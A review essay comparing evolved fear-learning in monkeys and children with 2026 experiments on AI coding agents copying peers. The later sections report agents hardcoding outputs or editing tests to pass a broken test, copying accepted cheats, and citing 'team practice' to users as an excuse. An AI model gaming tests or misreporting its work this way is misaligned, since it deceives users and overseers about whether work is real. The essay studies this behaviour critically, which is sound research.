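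Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015), in *Learning to fear depends on emotion and gaze interaction*, read the gun results differently. They propose that people learn fastest about whatever matters most to them at the moment, whether it is ancient, modern or even pleasant. In their experiment, students saw animated faces and received mild shocks. An angry face matters more when it looks straight at you, and a frightened face matters more when it looks away, towards some danger nearby. The researchers predicted that fear of each kind of face would form faster, grow larger and last longer with the gaze that made the face matter more. In the 61 students whose data they analysed, only two of these six predictions held. Fear of angry faces formed faster when the gaze was direct, and fear of frightened faces lasted longer when the gaze was averted. The experiment included no snakes, guns or flowers,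 so it bears only indirectly on ancestral threats.

Results from a different method are harder for Davey to explain. In 1989 Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed people 72 pictures, each followed at random by a shock, a tone or nothing. A shock followed a third of the snake or spider pictures, but people who feared these animals remembered the proportion as considerably higher. Later experiments added pictures of damaged electrical outlets or weapons. At the start, participants expected shocks after both the animals and the modern dangers. By the end, they had corrected their expectations for the modern dangers but still overestimated how often shocks had followed snakes or spiders. Since the initial expectations were similar, expectation alone can't easily account for the difference.

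The one exception was a picture of a man holding a knife. Students normally showed no such bias for it, but they did after a rapist armed with a knife had been at large near their campus, and again after a fellow student was stabbed to death. Recent experience can evidently produce the bias too.

These participants were all adults who had heard about snakes since childhood. Cook and Mineka's monkeys had never met a snake, a crocodile, a rabbit or a flower, so they had no reason to expect one to be more dangerous than another. The monkeys' history also counts against latent inhibition, which is slower learning about things an animal has often met without consequence, for the same reason it counts against immunisation. Language models come to any new text with expectations from their training, so they resemble Davey's adults more than they resemble the monkeys.

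Davey's answer was that the snake reactions on the tapes may not have matched the flowers or rabbit spliced in beside them. Vervet monkeys react differently to different predators. Davey suggested that the observers could have learned a similar code from older monkeys in the laboratory by linking the reaction to some general feature such as a wavy shape.

Öhman and Mineka reply that nobody has found such a code for predators in rhesus monkeys, and that laboratory-reared monkeys did not fear wavy objects such as electrical cords before the experiments. They add that such a code would strengthen the evolutionary argument, but this is true only if the code is inborn, and Davey had proposed that the monkeys learned it. The evidence about cords is also weaker than it seems, because a monkey could know what kind of object a reaction refers to without fearing that kind of object. A better reason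 to doubt Davey's proposal is that the observers had little opportunity to learn the code. Adult monkeys in the laboratory had no snakes to react to, and it is not obvious what else would have caused the same reaction. The monkeys could still have an inborn tendency to associate a certain display of fear with a certain kind of object, in which case the result would depend on the reaction to snakes as much as on the snakes themselves.

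### An ordinary association with an unusual limit

Heyes focused less on where the advantage came from than on whether learning from others needs its own mechanisms. In keeping with her broad definition, she classed observational conditioning with ordinary learning about how two events are related. Mineka and Cook reached a similar conclusion from their experiments on the mechanism.

Heyes's approach could explain an immunisation result that Mineka and Cook had thought nothing in research on conditioning predicted. Watching a calm demonstrator had protected monkeys better than spending time with snakes without a demonstrator. Heyes pointed out that the monkeys without a demonstrator had reached across the snakes for food, and so could have learned that snakes go with food. Similarly, in earlier experiments, rats that had learned that a tone signalled food later learned to fear it faster than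 rats that had received tones and food at unrelated times. The monkeys' result may therefore have been ordinary conditioning.

Selective learning is harder to explain by association alone, which predicts that an observer should learn about flowers as readily as about snakes when the two are equally noticeable. Heyes accepted that if the monkeys were responding to what the objects were, their learning was at least an unusual case of association. Such cases exist outside social learning, but she considered them rare. She therefore looked closely at the food task, because the claim that the association was selective depends on it.

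In that task, 13 monkeys were given four problems. In each, they saw two images on a screen and earned food by reaching towards the correct one. Two problems paired a snake with a red square, and the snake was correct in one and the square in the other. The other two paired flowers with a blue diamond in the same way. Six of the monkeys solved all four problems. They learned the flower problems at least as fast as the snake problems, which suggested that the snakes were not simply more noticeable.

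Heyes judged this conclusion "not secure" because a red square may be harder to tell from a snake than a blue diamond is from a flower. That would have slowed the monkeys on the snake problems and hidden any advantage that snakes had. She also wrote that the images differed from the stimuli used to test the monkeys' fear, while Öhman and Mineka say that they were exactly the ones used in the fear conditioning. Both could be true, because the monkeys in the fear experiments learned from images on a screen and then faced real toys in a box. Her objection about the coloured shapes is more serious, and pairing snakes and flowers with the same shape would have addressed it. More than half of the monkeys failed to solve all the problems, which is another reason for caution.

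The food task also could not rule out a more specific kind of salience. Öhman and Mineka report that people find a picture of a snake or spider among flowers and mushrooms faster than a flower or mushroom among snakes and spiders, and that people who fear one of these animals find it faster still. They suggest that evolution may have made ancestral dangers stand out in frightening situations so that animals learn about them. Monkeys watching another monkey panic would then show an advantage for snakes, but monkeys working calmly for food would not. This would still be preparedness, but it would act on attention, and monkeys could then learn the association through the ordinary process Heyes proposed. Her account of how monkeys learn is therefore compatible with an evolutionary account of what they learn most easily.

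### The look of feared animals

Snakes' advantage must depend on something the monkeys could see. A 1984 survey by Bennett-Levy and Marteau linked people's fear of animals to how slimy and ugly the animals seem and how fast and suddenly they move. Davey's 1994 ranking of British adults' fears put slugs, snakes, eels and worms near the top, and squirrels, guinea pigs and rabbits near the bottom. Perhaps learners respond to a few features that many feared animals share, rather than to snakes specifically. This tendency could also have evolved. Unlike a snake-specific bias, it would make a harmless, unfamiliar thing with those features as easy to learn to fear as a snake.

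Askew, Dunne and colleagues (2013), in *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears*, came close to testing this in children aged six to 11. Each child saw pictures of two unfamiliar things of the same kind, such as two caterpillars. One appeared ten times beside photographs of frightened faces, and the other ten times alone. The researchers told the children that the faces showed how people had reacted when they encountered the thing. The children answered questions about their fear before and after seeing the pictures. They also placed a toy figure of themselves on a board that represented a nature reserve and held the pictures, to show how close they would like to be to each thing.

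In the first experiment, 64 children learned about either Australian marsupials or flowers. Children in the flower group came to fear the flower they had seen with frightened faces about as much as those in the marsupial group came to fear the marsupial. Across the two groups, children put their figure about 42 centimetres from the animal or flower that had appeared with frightened faces and 21 centimetres from the other. The second experiment, with 59 children, replaced the flowers with caterpillars, chosen because they are slimy, like many feared animals. Children's fear of the caterpillars increased no more than their fear of the marsupials.

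The third experiment compared marsupials, snakes and worms in 82 children. Observational learning was no stronger for snakes than for marsupials. It was weaker for worms, which look something like snakes, on several of the questions but not on the nature reserve task. This is some evidence against a simple bias towards long, wriggly shapes, but six-year-olds may already be sure that worms are harmless.

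The monkey experiments rule out movement as the cause, but little else. Nobody has given naive monkeys a harmless object with the outline or texture of the toy snakes.

### Children who learn to fear flowers

More than one study has found that children can learn to fear flowers, which is a problem for preparedness whatever features matter. In *Maternal Modeling and the Acquisition of Fear and Avoidance in Toddlers*, Dubi, Rapee and colleagues (2007) showed 71 toddlers a rubber snake or spider and a rubber mushroom or flower while their mothers reacted to each object with either a negative or a positive expression. When the toddlers saw the objects again after one minute and after ten, they were more afraid of an object, and kept further from it, if their mother had reacted negatively to it. It made no difference whether the object was a snake or a flower. This is the closest human counterpart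 to the monkey experiments, because the toddlers watched a live demonstrator and the researchers measured what they did with the objects.

Later work also looked for differences in speed and persistence. Dunne, Reynolds and Askew (2017), in *Stimulus fear relevance and the speed, magnitude, and robustness*, report three experiments with 290 children aged six to ten. Some children saw a marsupial or a flower paired with a frightened face once, others 10 or 30 times. Children did not learn to fear marsupials in fewer pairings than flowers, and their fear of marsupials was no more persistent, even after three rounds of extinction over three weeks. Fear of snakes was neither stronger nor more robust than fear of marsupials.

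Askew and colleagues take their results as evidence against preparedness and consider them compatible with an explanation based on experience, since most of the things in the pictures were new to the children. This reasoning is fair for the marsupials and the unusual flowers. But the children in the third experiment began with stronger fear beliefs about snakes than about marsupials or worms, so an expectancy bias should also have helped them learn about snakes, and the lack of any such advantage is hard to explain with either theory.

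The children may have responded differently from the monkeys because their experiences were much milder. They saw a still photograph of a frightened face, or their mother pulling a face at a rubber mushroom, while the monkeys saw another monkey in terror. Öhman and Mineka distinguish emotional fear learning from a more deliberate kind, in which a person learns what predicts what without becoming very afraid. Dubi and colleagues suggested that their toddlers had learned only in the second way. Askew and colleagues thought this less likely after getting the same result with a different procedure, but their procedure was, if anything, milder, and most of their measures relied on children reporting what they believed. Researchers can't settle the question because frightening children enough to test it would be unethical.

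Adults who watched a stronger display did show a difference. In a 1978 experiment by Hygge and Öhman, participants watched someone they took for a fellow participant pretend to be intensely afraid of certain pictures. According to Dunne and colleagues, the observers at first reacted about equally to all the pictures they had learned to fear. Their reactions to mushrooms, berries and flowers then disappeared immediately, but their reactions to snakes, spiders and rats did not. The intensity of the display may explain why this result differs from the children's. But the adults had also had many more years to form opinions about rats, so preparedness and expectancy bias both predict the adults' result.

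### Other species

Work on other animals suggests that observation is not generally a poor way to learn about harmless things, which might otherwise have explained why monkeys failed to learn about flowers. Askew and colleagues cite experiments in which rats and red-winged blackbirds learned fairly easily, by observing others, to avoid things that had posed no threat to their ancestors. Heyes describes a 1971 study in which rats watched another rat sniff a candle flame and get burned. The observers later avoided the candle. A lit candle is dangerous, but rats can hardly have evolved a special readiness to fear one. European blackbirds can also learn from other birds what to attack, as Curio found, and Heyes counts this as observational conditioning.

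Observers can learn about arbitrary cues very early in life. Heyes describes day-old chicks that watched a motor-driven arrow "peck" at one of several coloured pinheads and then preferred to peck at pinheads of that colour. The colour of a pinhead has no more ancestral significance for a chick than a silk flower has for a monkey.

These findings do not contradict Cook and Mineka's, because they involve different animals and often different outcomes. Pecking at a colour, refusing a food and panicking at an object may well draw on different kinds of learning. But the findings do show that the monkeys' limit is not a general property of learning by observation. To find out whether rats or birds have limits of their own, researchers would need an experiment like the one with the spliced tapes.

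Monkey species may also differ from one another. In Masataka's 1993 study of squirrel monkeys, experience with live insects seemed to bring out a fear of snakes. Davey used this to argue that experience with one kind of thing can prepare an animal to fear another, so a monkey that has never seen a snake may already be prepared to fear one. Öhman and Mineka answer that fear of snakes is probably closer to inborn in squirrel monkeys than in rhesus monkeys, and that the study's method had serious flaws. In any case, Cook and Mineka's observers showed little fear of the toy snakes or the crocodile before training, so their experience in the laboratory had not been enough to bring out the fear.

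### How far the monkey result can be trusted

Much of the case for an evolved readiness to fear snakes therefore rests on a few dozen monkeys in one laboratory. Öhman and Mineka called the monkey experiments the most conclusive evidence they had. They relied on Cook and Mineka's papers for the selective result, as did Askew and colleagues in 2013 and Dunne and colleagues in 2017. None of them mentions a replication by another laboratory. Öhman and Mineka also wrote that the conclusion applied mainly to rhesus monkeys, and argued that it extended to people using human data that now look weaker than they did in 2001.

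The selective result is still reasonably well supported, since it held with three different kinds of tape. Given the monkeys' upbringing, prior beliefs about the objects are very unlikely to have caused it, and the most plausible explanation is an evolved bias of some kind. The experiments cannot show whether that bias favours snakes and crocodiles themselves, some feature they share, or a match between the objects and the way a monkey reacts to a snake.

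## What agents pick up from a peer's messages

Agents can learn selectively from their peers only if they learn from them at all. Several experiments in 2026 tested this by controlling what a peer wrote, or how it played a game, and recording what other agents did next. The results depended heavily on the model. Some never copied a cheating peer, while others went from rarely cheating to almost always cheating.

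### A teammate that admits to cheating

Ozer and colleagues put each of the 1,260 agents in their team chat experiment under some pressure. They told it that it had already failed three times, that the team lead had criticised those attempts, and that the task counted only if every test passed. They also told it to work alone and not discuss its task. Teammates had different functions to write, so they could not copy each other's code.

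The scripted teammate admitted, "I just hardcoded the expected value so all tests pass", and claimed that everyone does this with broken tests. This message and the honest report both broke the rule against discussing tasks, so that breach cannot explain any difference in their effects.

Sixty agents of each model worked with each kind of teammate. The table shows how many of the 60 cheated, either by editing the test file or by submitting code that passed the bad test. The last column shows how many agents opened their teammate's message, out of the 120 whose teammate posted one.

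| Model | Admission of cheating | Silent teammate | Honest report | Opened the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59 | 47 | 27 | 118 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 54 | 47 | 44 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 50 | 44 | 105 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 59 | 60 | 59 | 115 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 115 |
| All models | 278 (66.2%) | 264 (62.9%) | 234 (55.7%) | 665 (79.2%) |

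DeepSeek V4 Pro moved the most. Its results are also a good way to see how odds work, since the odds of cheating are the number of agents that cheated divided by the number that did not:

- Silent teammate: 47 cheated and 13 did not, so the odds were 47/13, or about 3.6.
- Admission: 59 cheated and one did not, so the odds were 59. That is about 16 times the odds with a silent teammate.
- Honest report: 27 cheated and 33 did not, so the odds were 27/33, or about 0.8. That is 0.23 times the odds with a silent teammate, a reduction by a factor of about 4.4.

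The honest report had the larger effect on DeepSeek in percentage points, but the admission had the larger effect in odds. The odds figure of 16 depends on the single agent that held out, and it would have been about 8 if two had. On either scale, 60 agents per group are too few to determine which message was stronger.

Across all seven models, the admission raised cheating by only 3.3 percentage points, from 264 of 420 agents beside a silent teammate to 278 of 420 after the admission. These totals give an odds ratio of 1.16, but Ozer and colleagues report a pooled odds ratio of 1.96, meaning that the odds of cheating almost doubled.

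The larger figure comes from a regression that compares each agent with agents of the same model working on the same task. A model that always or never cheats adds nothing to this comparison, so the two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol drop out, and Gemini nearly does. Among the remaining three models, 159 of 180 agents cheated after the admission and 144 of 180 beside a silent teammate. That gives an odds ratio of 1.89, close to the published one. The honest report also has a stronger effect in the regression, with an odds ratio of 0.35 compared with 0.74 when all agents are pooled.

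Both figures are correct, but the 3.3 points describe an equal mix of these seven models, while the 1.96 describes only the models that had room to change. Even the 1.96 averages over models that responded very differently. The admission produced 14 more cheaters overall: 12 more for DeepSeek, seven more for Qwen, four fewer for Kimi and one fewer for Gemini. The honest report produced 30 fewer cheaters, 20 of them DeepSeek agents. Qwen's differences were not significant on their own. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that DeepSeek follows its teammates, but much weaker evidence about models in general.

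The honest report lowered cheating in the main experiment, but not in an exploratory set of 60 teams, each with agents from three different companies. In these teams, 60.0% of agents cheated beside a silent teammate, 65.0% after the honest report, and 71.7% after the admission. The mixture of models varied from team to team, so the different result may be due to chance.

### The excuse spreads too

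Agents often explain their actions in their working notes or in the final report to the user. Ozer and colleagues searched these texts for claims that cheating was normal or common. Of the 278 agents that cheated after the admission, 38 (13.7%) made such claims, compared with 9 of the 264 (3.4%) that cheated when their teammate was silent.

The teammate had claimed that "everyone" did it. The agents usually narrowed this to a custom of the group they had just joined. One DeepSeek agent told its user that it was "following the team's established practice", although it had heard of it from one teammate in one message. DeepSeek showed the largest effect here too. After the admission, 35.6% of its cheating agents called cheating normal, compared with 2.1% of those with a silent teammate.

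The admission did not raise Kimi K3's rate of cheating, but the share of its cheating agents that called cheating normal rose from 8.0% to 19.6%. About two-thirds of Kimi agents had written code that passed the bad test before the teammate posted anything. The message came too late to cause their cheating, but they could still use it as an excuse. An agent can evidently adopt a peer's justification without copying its behaviour, so a researcher who reads only the explanations would overestimate the peer's effect on behaviour.

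Two AI judges did most of the coding, and their agreement on this measure was only moderate after allowing for how rare the claims were. A human coder who did not know which teammate an agent had worked with found a slightly larger difference than the judges did, with claims from seven of 56 sampled cheaters after the admission and none of 52 beside a silent teammate. The admission combined an act, a method and an excuse, while the honest report contained nothing like "everyone does it". This is a more serious limit, because DeepSeek might have followed any of the admission's three parts.

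### Agents that did not follow

The Claude agents read the teammate's admission of cheating and did not cheat themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user about the cheating in more than 90% of its final reports, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87%. No other model did so in more than 20%. Two Opus agents also urged the teammate in the chat to tell its own user. These agents learned from a peer without copying it, like the monkey in Heyes's example that chose the other object after seeing an empty one lifted.

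Ozer and colleagues concluded that a peer influences an agent only while the agent is still deciding. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this well, since 155 of its 180 agents already passed the bad test the first time they ran the tests. DeepSeek and Qwen also fit, since only 20% of their agents had cheated that early. Gemini does not fit, because only 3.3% of its agents passed the bad test on their first run and nearly all opened the message, yet nearly all cheated whatever it contained. The Claude agents had not cheated by their first run either, and no message changed their behavior. An agent probably has to be undecided for a peer to influence it, but that is clearly not enough.

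The real agents showed little sign of influencing one another, mostly because only 60 of the 1,260 posted anything. Among DeepSeek agents in teams where another real agent had posted, 65.2% of those that read the post cheated, compared with 60.0% of those that did not read it. Half of the teams had instructions warning that a human auditor reviewed the chat, which raised the share of agents that discussed their tasks there from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the posts flagged the broken test, so the agents may have treated the auditor as someone to report to.

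### Accepted and rejected cheats

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) let agents see the cheating code itself, whereas the teammate in Ozer and colleagues' study only described its cheat. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. As in the team chat, each programming problem had a faulty test that no correct code could pass, and the instructions forbade working around it. Agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

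Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The record had a far larger effect than the team chat, and Vaid then changed one thing at a time to find out what caused the record's effect.

Much of the effect of a peer's messages came from signs that cheating had been approved. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Approval could also lead agents to cheat when they had no cheat to copy. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record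 and no such sentence.

Vaid showed some agents an accepted cheat as a teammate's work and others the identical code as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents in the first group cheated, as did 72 of 84 in the second, so most of the effect did not require a peer. Agents in both groups saw a method that worked on a problem where every honest method failed, and most used it. The form of the code also mattered, since agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11 of 84).

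Warnings from honest peers reduced cheating, at least when they came before the system had approved the cheat. When the record carried no labels, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. In a separate comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about an accepted one. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

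Vaid also tested whether the cheating outlasted the example. Agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. So the effect extended to another task, which copying the code would not explain, but it mostly disappeared once the conversation ended. This is what one would expect if the change lies in the context and not in a lasting disposition.

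The same kind of cheat spread on one programming problem but not on another. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 again never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But other Claude models have copied cheats in other settings. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated, then gave the code those models wrote to other models as examples for new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 adopted one form of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. Claude Opus 5 did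 so in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. However, when GPT-5.5 retried tasks after failing its first attempt, it cheated on roughly 15% to 25% of them. Models may therefore rank differently in their resistance to bad examples when the setting changes.

The second form of cheat in the same study spread much less, with Claude Opus 4.7 taking it up in only 15% to 19% of submissions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the first form looked like ordinary supporting files for a test, while the second looked like a stray command unrelated to the task. The difference resembles selective learning, but it could arise without any special readiness to learn one kind of misconduct. Each form came mainly from a different source model, and the first was easier to mistake for good practice, so observers may have been responding to the demonstrator or to how useful the code looked.

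### What happened to the peer

In the experiment with coloured squares, people learned from the shocks that a demonstrator received, and agents also respond to what happens to someone else. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. With weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% once it read that a peer had been fined. Gemini 3 Flash went from 12% to 80%.

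News that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, and lowered compliance significantly in only two of the 12 models. Some of the others already complied so rarely under weak enforcement that their compliance could hardly fall further. Okamoto and colleagues note that an agent can also learn from news of a fine how likely punishment is. An agent that simply weighed the cost of a fine against the price of a certified supplier would change its choice too, even if it had no tendency to imitate others.

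Models also differ in how much a group can change their opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations with nine models, both the majority's opinion and each model's own bias influenced the model's opinion, and their relative influence varied by topic.

### Games that changed the players

These experiments all counted particular acts, but *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* measured whether dealing with other agents changed how a model described its own values. Agents played three-player versions of well-known games in which players can cooperate or betray one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each pair of players earned three points apiece if both cooperated and one apiece if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned five and the other nothing.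 The other games were Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, and Stag Hunt, where the best outcome depends on trust. Each game had five rounds, each with a short chat followed by a decision.

The researchers gave a player yes-or-no questionnaires on 12 traits before and after a game. Six traits were prosocial (such as agreeableness), four were antisocial (such as Machiavellianism, roughly a readiness to manipulate people), and two concerned risk. A trait's score was the share of answers that matched it. The researchers ran over 3,500 games with four models, and all three players in a game used the same model.

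In uniform groups, every player had the same default system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This prompt described the player as competitive and mentioned neither kindness nor deceit. In mixed groups, one player had the default prompt, one had a benevolent prompt that valued honesty and cooperation, and one had a malicious prompt to win by any means, including lies. The researchers tracked only the default player. The table shows the change in two of that player's traits, in percentage points. The last two columns show the results for mixed groups when the researchers tried to prevent the change.

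| Model and trait | Uniform group | Mixed group | Mixed, system prompt repeated | Mixed, own traits restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, agreeableness | −9 | −15 | −29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Machiavellianism | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, agreeableness | −17 | −32 | −46 | −6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Machiavellianism | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, agreeableness | +4 | +3 | −9 | +7 |
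| Qwen2.5-72B, Machiavellianism | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b, agreeableness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Machiavellianism | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The direction of change varied by trait and by model. DeepSeek and Llama became more antisocial, especially in mixed groups, while Qwen became less Machiavellian in both kinds of group. The OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, hardly changed on either trait but became more willing to cooperate with other AI systems. DeepSeek also became more willing to cooperate with copies of itself, even as it grew less agreeable. The researchers' term for the effect, "misalignment contagion", fits two of the four models, DeepSeek and Llama.

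Across the four antisocial traits, DeepSeek's scores rose by an average of 13.5 points in uniform groups, which had no malicious player, and about 23 points in mixed groups, which did. Competition without a malicious player therefore produced nearly 60% of the rise seen in mixed groups. For Llama, the averages were 10.5 and 35 points, so the share was only about 30%. In Llama at least, who else was in the group made a large difference, and a benevolent third player did not cancel out the malicious player's effect.

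The uniform groups do not isolate the effect of the game, however, because their players also talked to one another and could break their promises. Separating the two causes would have required a player that read the rules without playing, or one whose opponents always cooperated.

Players running on the same model may also behave alike without influencing each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a case in which 30 agents started work on a shared program at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate versions the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Several players that turn hostile together could be reacting in the same way to the same rules.

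A malicious opponent sets an example, but it also exploits the other players, and they respond. In one prisoner's dilemma in a mixed group, three Llama players agreed to cooperate, but one defected immediately. The default player defected against it in the next round. A player that has just lost to a liar might endorse manipulation because it has copied the liar, or because it has concluded that trusting others is a losing strategy in this game. We can't tell which from the questionnaires. The player also answered them with the whole game still in its context, so the new scores may reflect a temporary reaction, much like the cheating that faded when Vaid's fresh agents took over.

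### Why repeating the instructions backfired

A model tends to give less weight to its system prompt as a conversation grows. To counter this, the researchers repeated the prompt before every turn, but this made DeepSeek and Llama considerably more antisocial than they were without the repetition. Qwen, which had become less Machiavellian without any intervention, became more Machiavellian when the prompt was repeated.

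The researchers favour the explanation that much of a model's character never appears in its system prompt. The default players had been agreeable from the start because of their training, but the prompt did not mention this, so repeating it could not preserve that trait. The wording probably made matters worse, since it began by describing the player as a competitive game player. Repeating this at every turn would reinforce the competitiveness.

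The researchers' alternative was steering with implicit traits. Before a game, they measured which traits a model already had and counted any score above 85% as a core trait. At each turn, they then repeated the system prompt and added statements that matched the core traits, such as "it is important to treat other people with kindness and respect". This did better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons, but some effects remained. Llama's belief that the ends justify the means still rose by 20 points, compared with 31 without any intervention. The reminders also had to be constant, since Llama's Machiavellianism rose by 39 points when they appeared on only about a quarter of turns.

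This test is partly circular, because the statements came from the same set of questionnaires that the researchers used to measure the traits. A model that has just read that kindness matters will naturally agree with a questionnaire item about kindness. The antisocial scores are better evidence, because they fell even though no core trait was antisocial.

It is also unclear whether the traits had to be the model's own. The core traits were nearly all prosocial, so the players mostly received reminders to be kind and cooperative. The same reminders might have worked on a model that had never shown those traits. Giving players randomly chosen prosocial statements would have tested this.

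### Warnings on a social network

Outside the laboratory, agents can read messages from many peers, not just one scripted peer. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, many of which run on software called OpenClaw. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. To find posts that might prompt other agents to act, they counted any post with at least one word or phrase such as "run", "must" or "how to". By this measure, 18.4% of posts contained instructions.

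Manik and Wang then sorted the comments by keyword into endorsements, warnings, insults and everything else. Most comments fell into the last group. Posts with instructions drew a larger share of warnings than other posts, and slightly fewer endorsements. Insults were rare on both kinds of post. They interpret this as agents enforcing norms on one another without human moderators.

The keyword method supports a weaker claim because "use" and "should" appear in plenty of harmless advice, and longer posts are more likely to contain one of the listed words. A comment containing "risky" might be a warning to the author or just a discussion of risk. There were also about seven posts for every comment, so most posts received no reply.

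The bigger gap for the question of learning is that the data do not show whether any agent followed an instruction or whether a warning stopped any agent. The experiments give some reason to think that warnings matter, since one or two of them sharply reduced cheating in Vaid's teams. But posting a warning shows only how an agent responds in public. In the team chat, both the agents that cheated and the agents that reported cheating mostly said nothing to their teammate, so comments alone would have revealed very little about either group.

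### The missing comparison

Cook and Mineka kept the frightened monkey the same and changed what it appeared to fear, whereas most of the experiments on agents keep the task the same and change the peer's conduct or character. Comparing a teammate that cheated with one that did not is like comparing a frightened monkey with a calm one. Such a comparison can show that the demonstration matters, but not that observers learn some things from it more easily than others.

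Vaid's shared record comes closest to the spliced tapes, because the same code appeared under different labels. But the code was always a cheat on a programming test, and the labels changed whether the system approved of it. A matching experiment would hold the approval fixed and change only the behaviour.

Without that comparison, the Claude models' record in the team chat is hard to interpret. They would score zero whether they resisted cheating in particular or ignored teammates' habits in general. Their reports to users show that they took in the message, but nobody tested whether they would have adopted a harmless habit from the same teammate, such as a way of naming variables. If they had adopted one, their refusal to cheat would look much more like the monkeys' failure to learn a fear of flowers. DeepSeek, by contrast, followed the teammate towards both cheating and honesty, which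 looks more like deference to the team than a special readiness to learn misconduct.

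## Whether content decides what spreads between agents

To test whether content affects what spreads, researchers have to give agents different things to adopt or pass on and compare the results. They have tried this with stories, ideologies and arbitrary habits.

### What survives retelling

In a transmission chain, the laboratory version of the telephone game, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of experiments on how culture spreads, people in these chains pass on negative information better than positive, and social information better than nonsocial.

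Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran transmission chains on ChatGPT-3, using material from five earlier experiments with people. They asked the model to summarise a text, then to summarise its own summary, and so on for three steps, with five chains per experiment. The model favoured the same kinds of detail as people had. Negative details survived more often than positive ones by about 12 percentage points, social details more often than nonsocial ones by 32 points, and details about a threat more often than other statements by 52 points.

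The model may have kept the threats just because they mattered for the task, though the result resembles the monkeys' readiness to learn about snakes. The text in that experiment was a report on a product, such as a running shoe, and the task was to help a friend who wanted to buy one. A warning about sprained ankles is more useful to that friend than a note that the fabric may smell. Most of the loss also happened in the first summary, before any summary had been passed on.

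Later studies disagree about negative content. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports that the emotions in ChatGPT's retellings stayed stable. The two results may be compatible, because 1,068 people rated whole retellings in that study, while Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted surviving details. A model could keep the bad news and add something cheerful to balance it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) mentions another chain experiment, in which models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information.

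Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains, of 100 steps, on Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model received the previous text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. For one experiment, the researchers wrote five versions of a post by someone leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle for a new one, with the same core facts but a different emotion in each. They ran 100 chains from each post and had a language model judge which of the five emotions best described the text. At the end of each chain, they also asked for a version for a human reader. The table shows how many texts still had their original emotion.

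| Original emotion | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Version for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

By the end of the chains, 61% of the posts that started out disgusted had become hopeful and 33% had become anxious, and 68% of the posts that started out hopeful had become joyful.

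This design is fairly close to the spliced tapes because the model, the instruction and the core facts stayed the same while the emotion changed. However, the researchers wrote only one post for each emotion, so even a hundred chains from the disgusted post can't show how disgust spreads in general. The judge also had to pick one of the five emotions, so a post that had lost nearly all its feeling could still count as anxious.

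The last column is another reason for caution. When the model wrote for a person instead of an agent, the share of anxious texts fell from 96% to 27% in a single step. If the model had a fixed limit on which emotions it could pass on, the audience should not have made so much difference.

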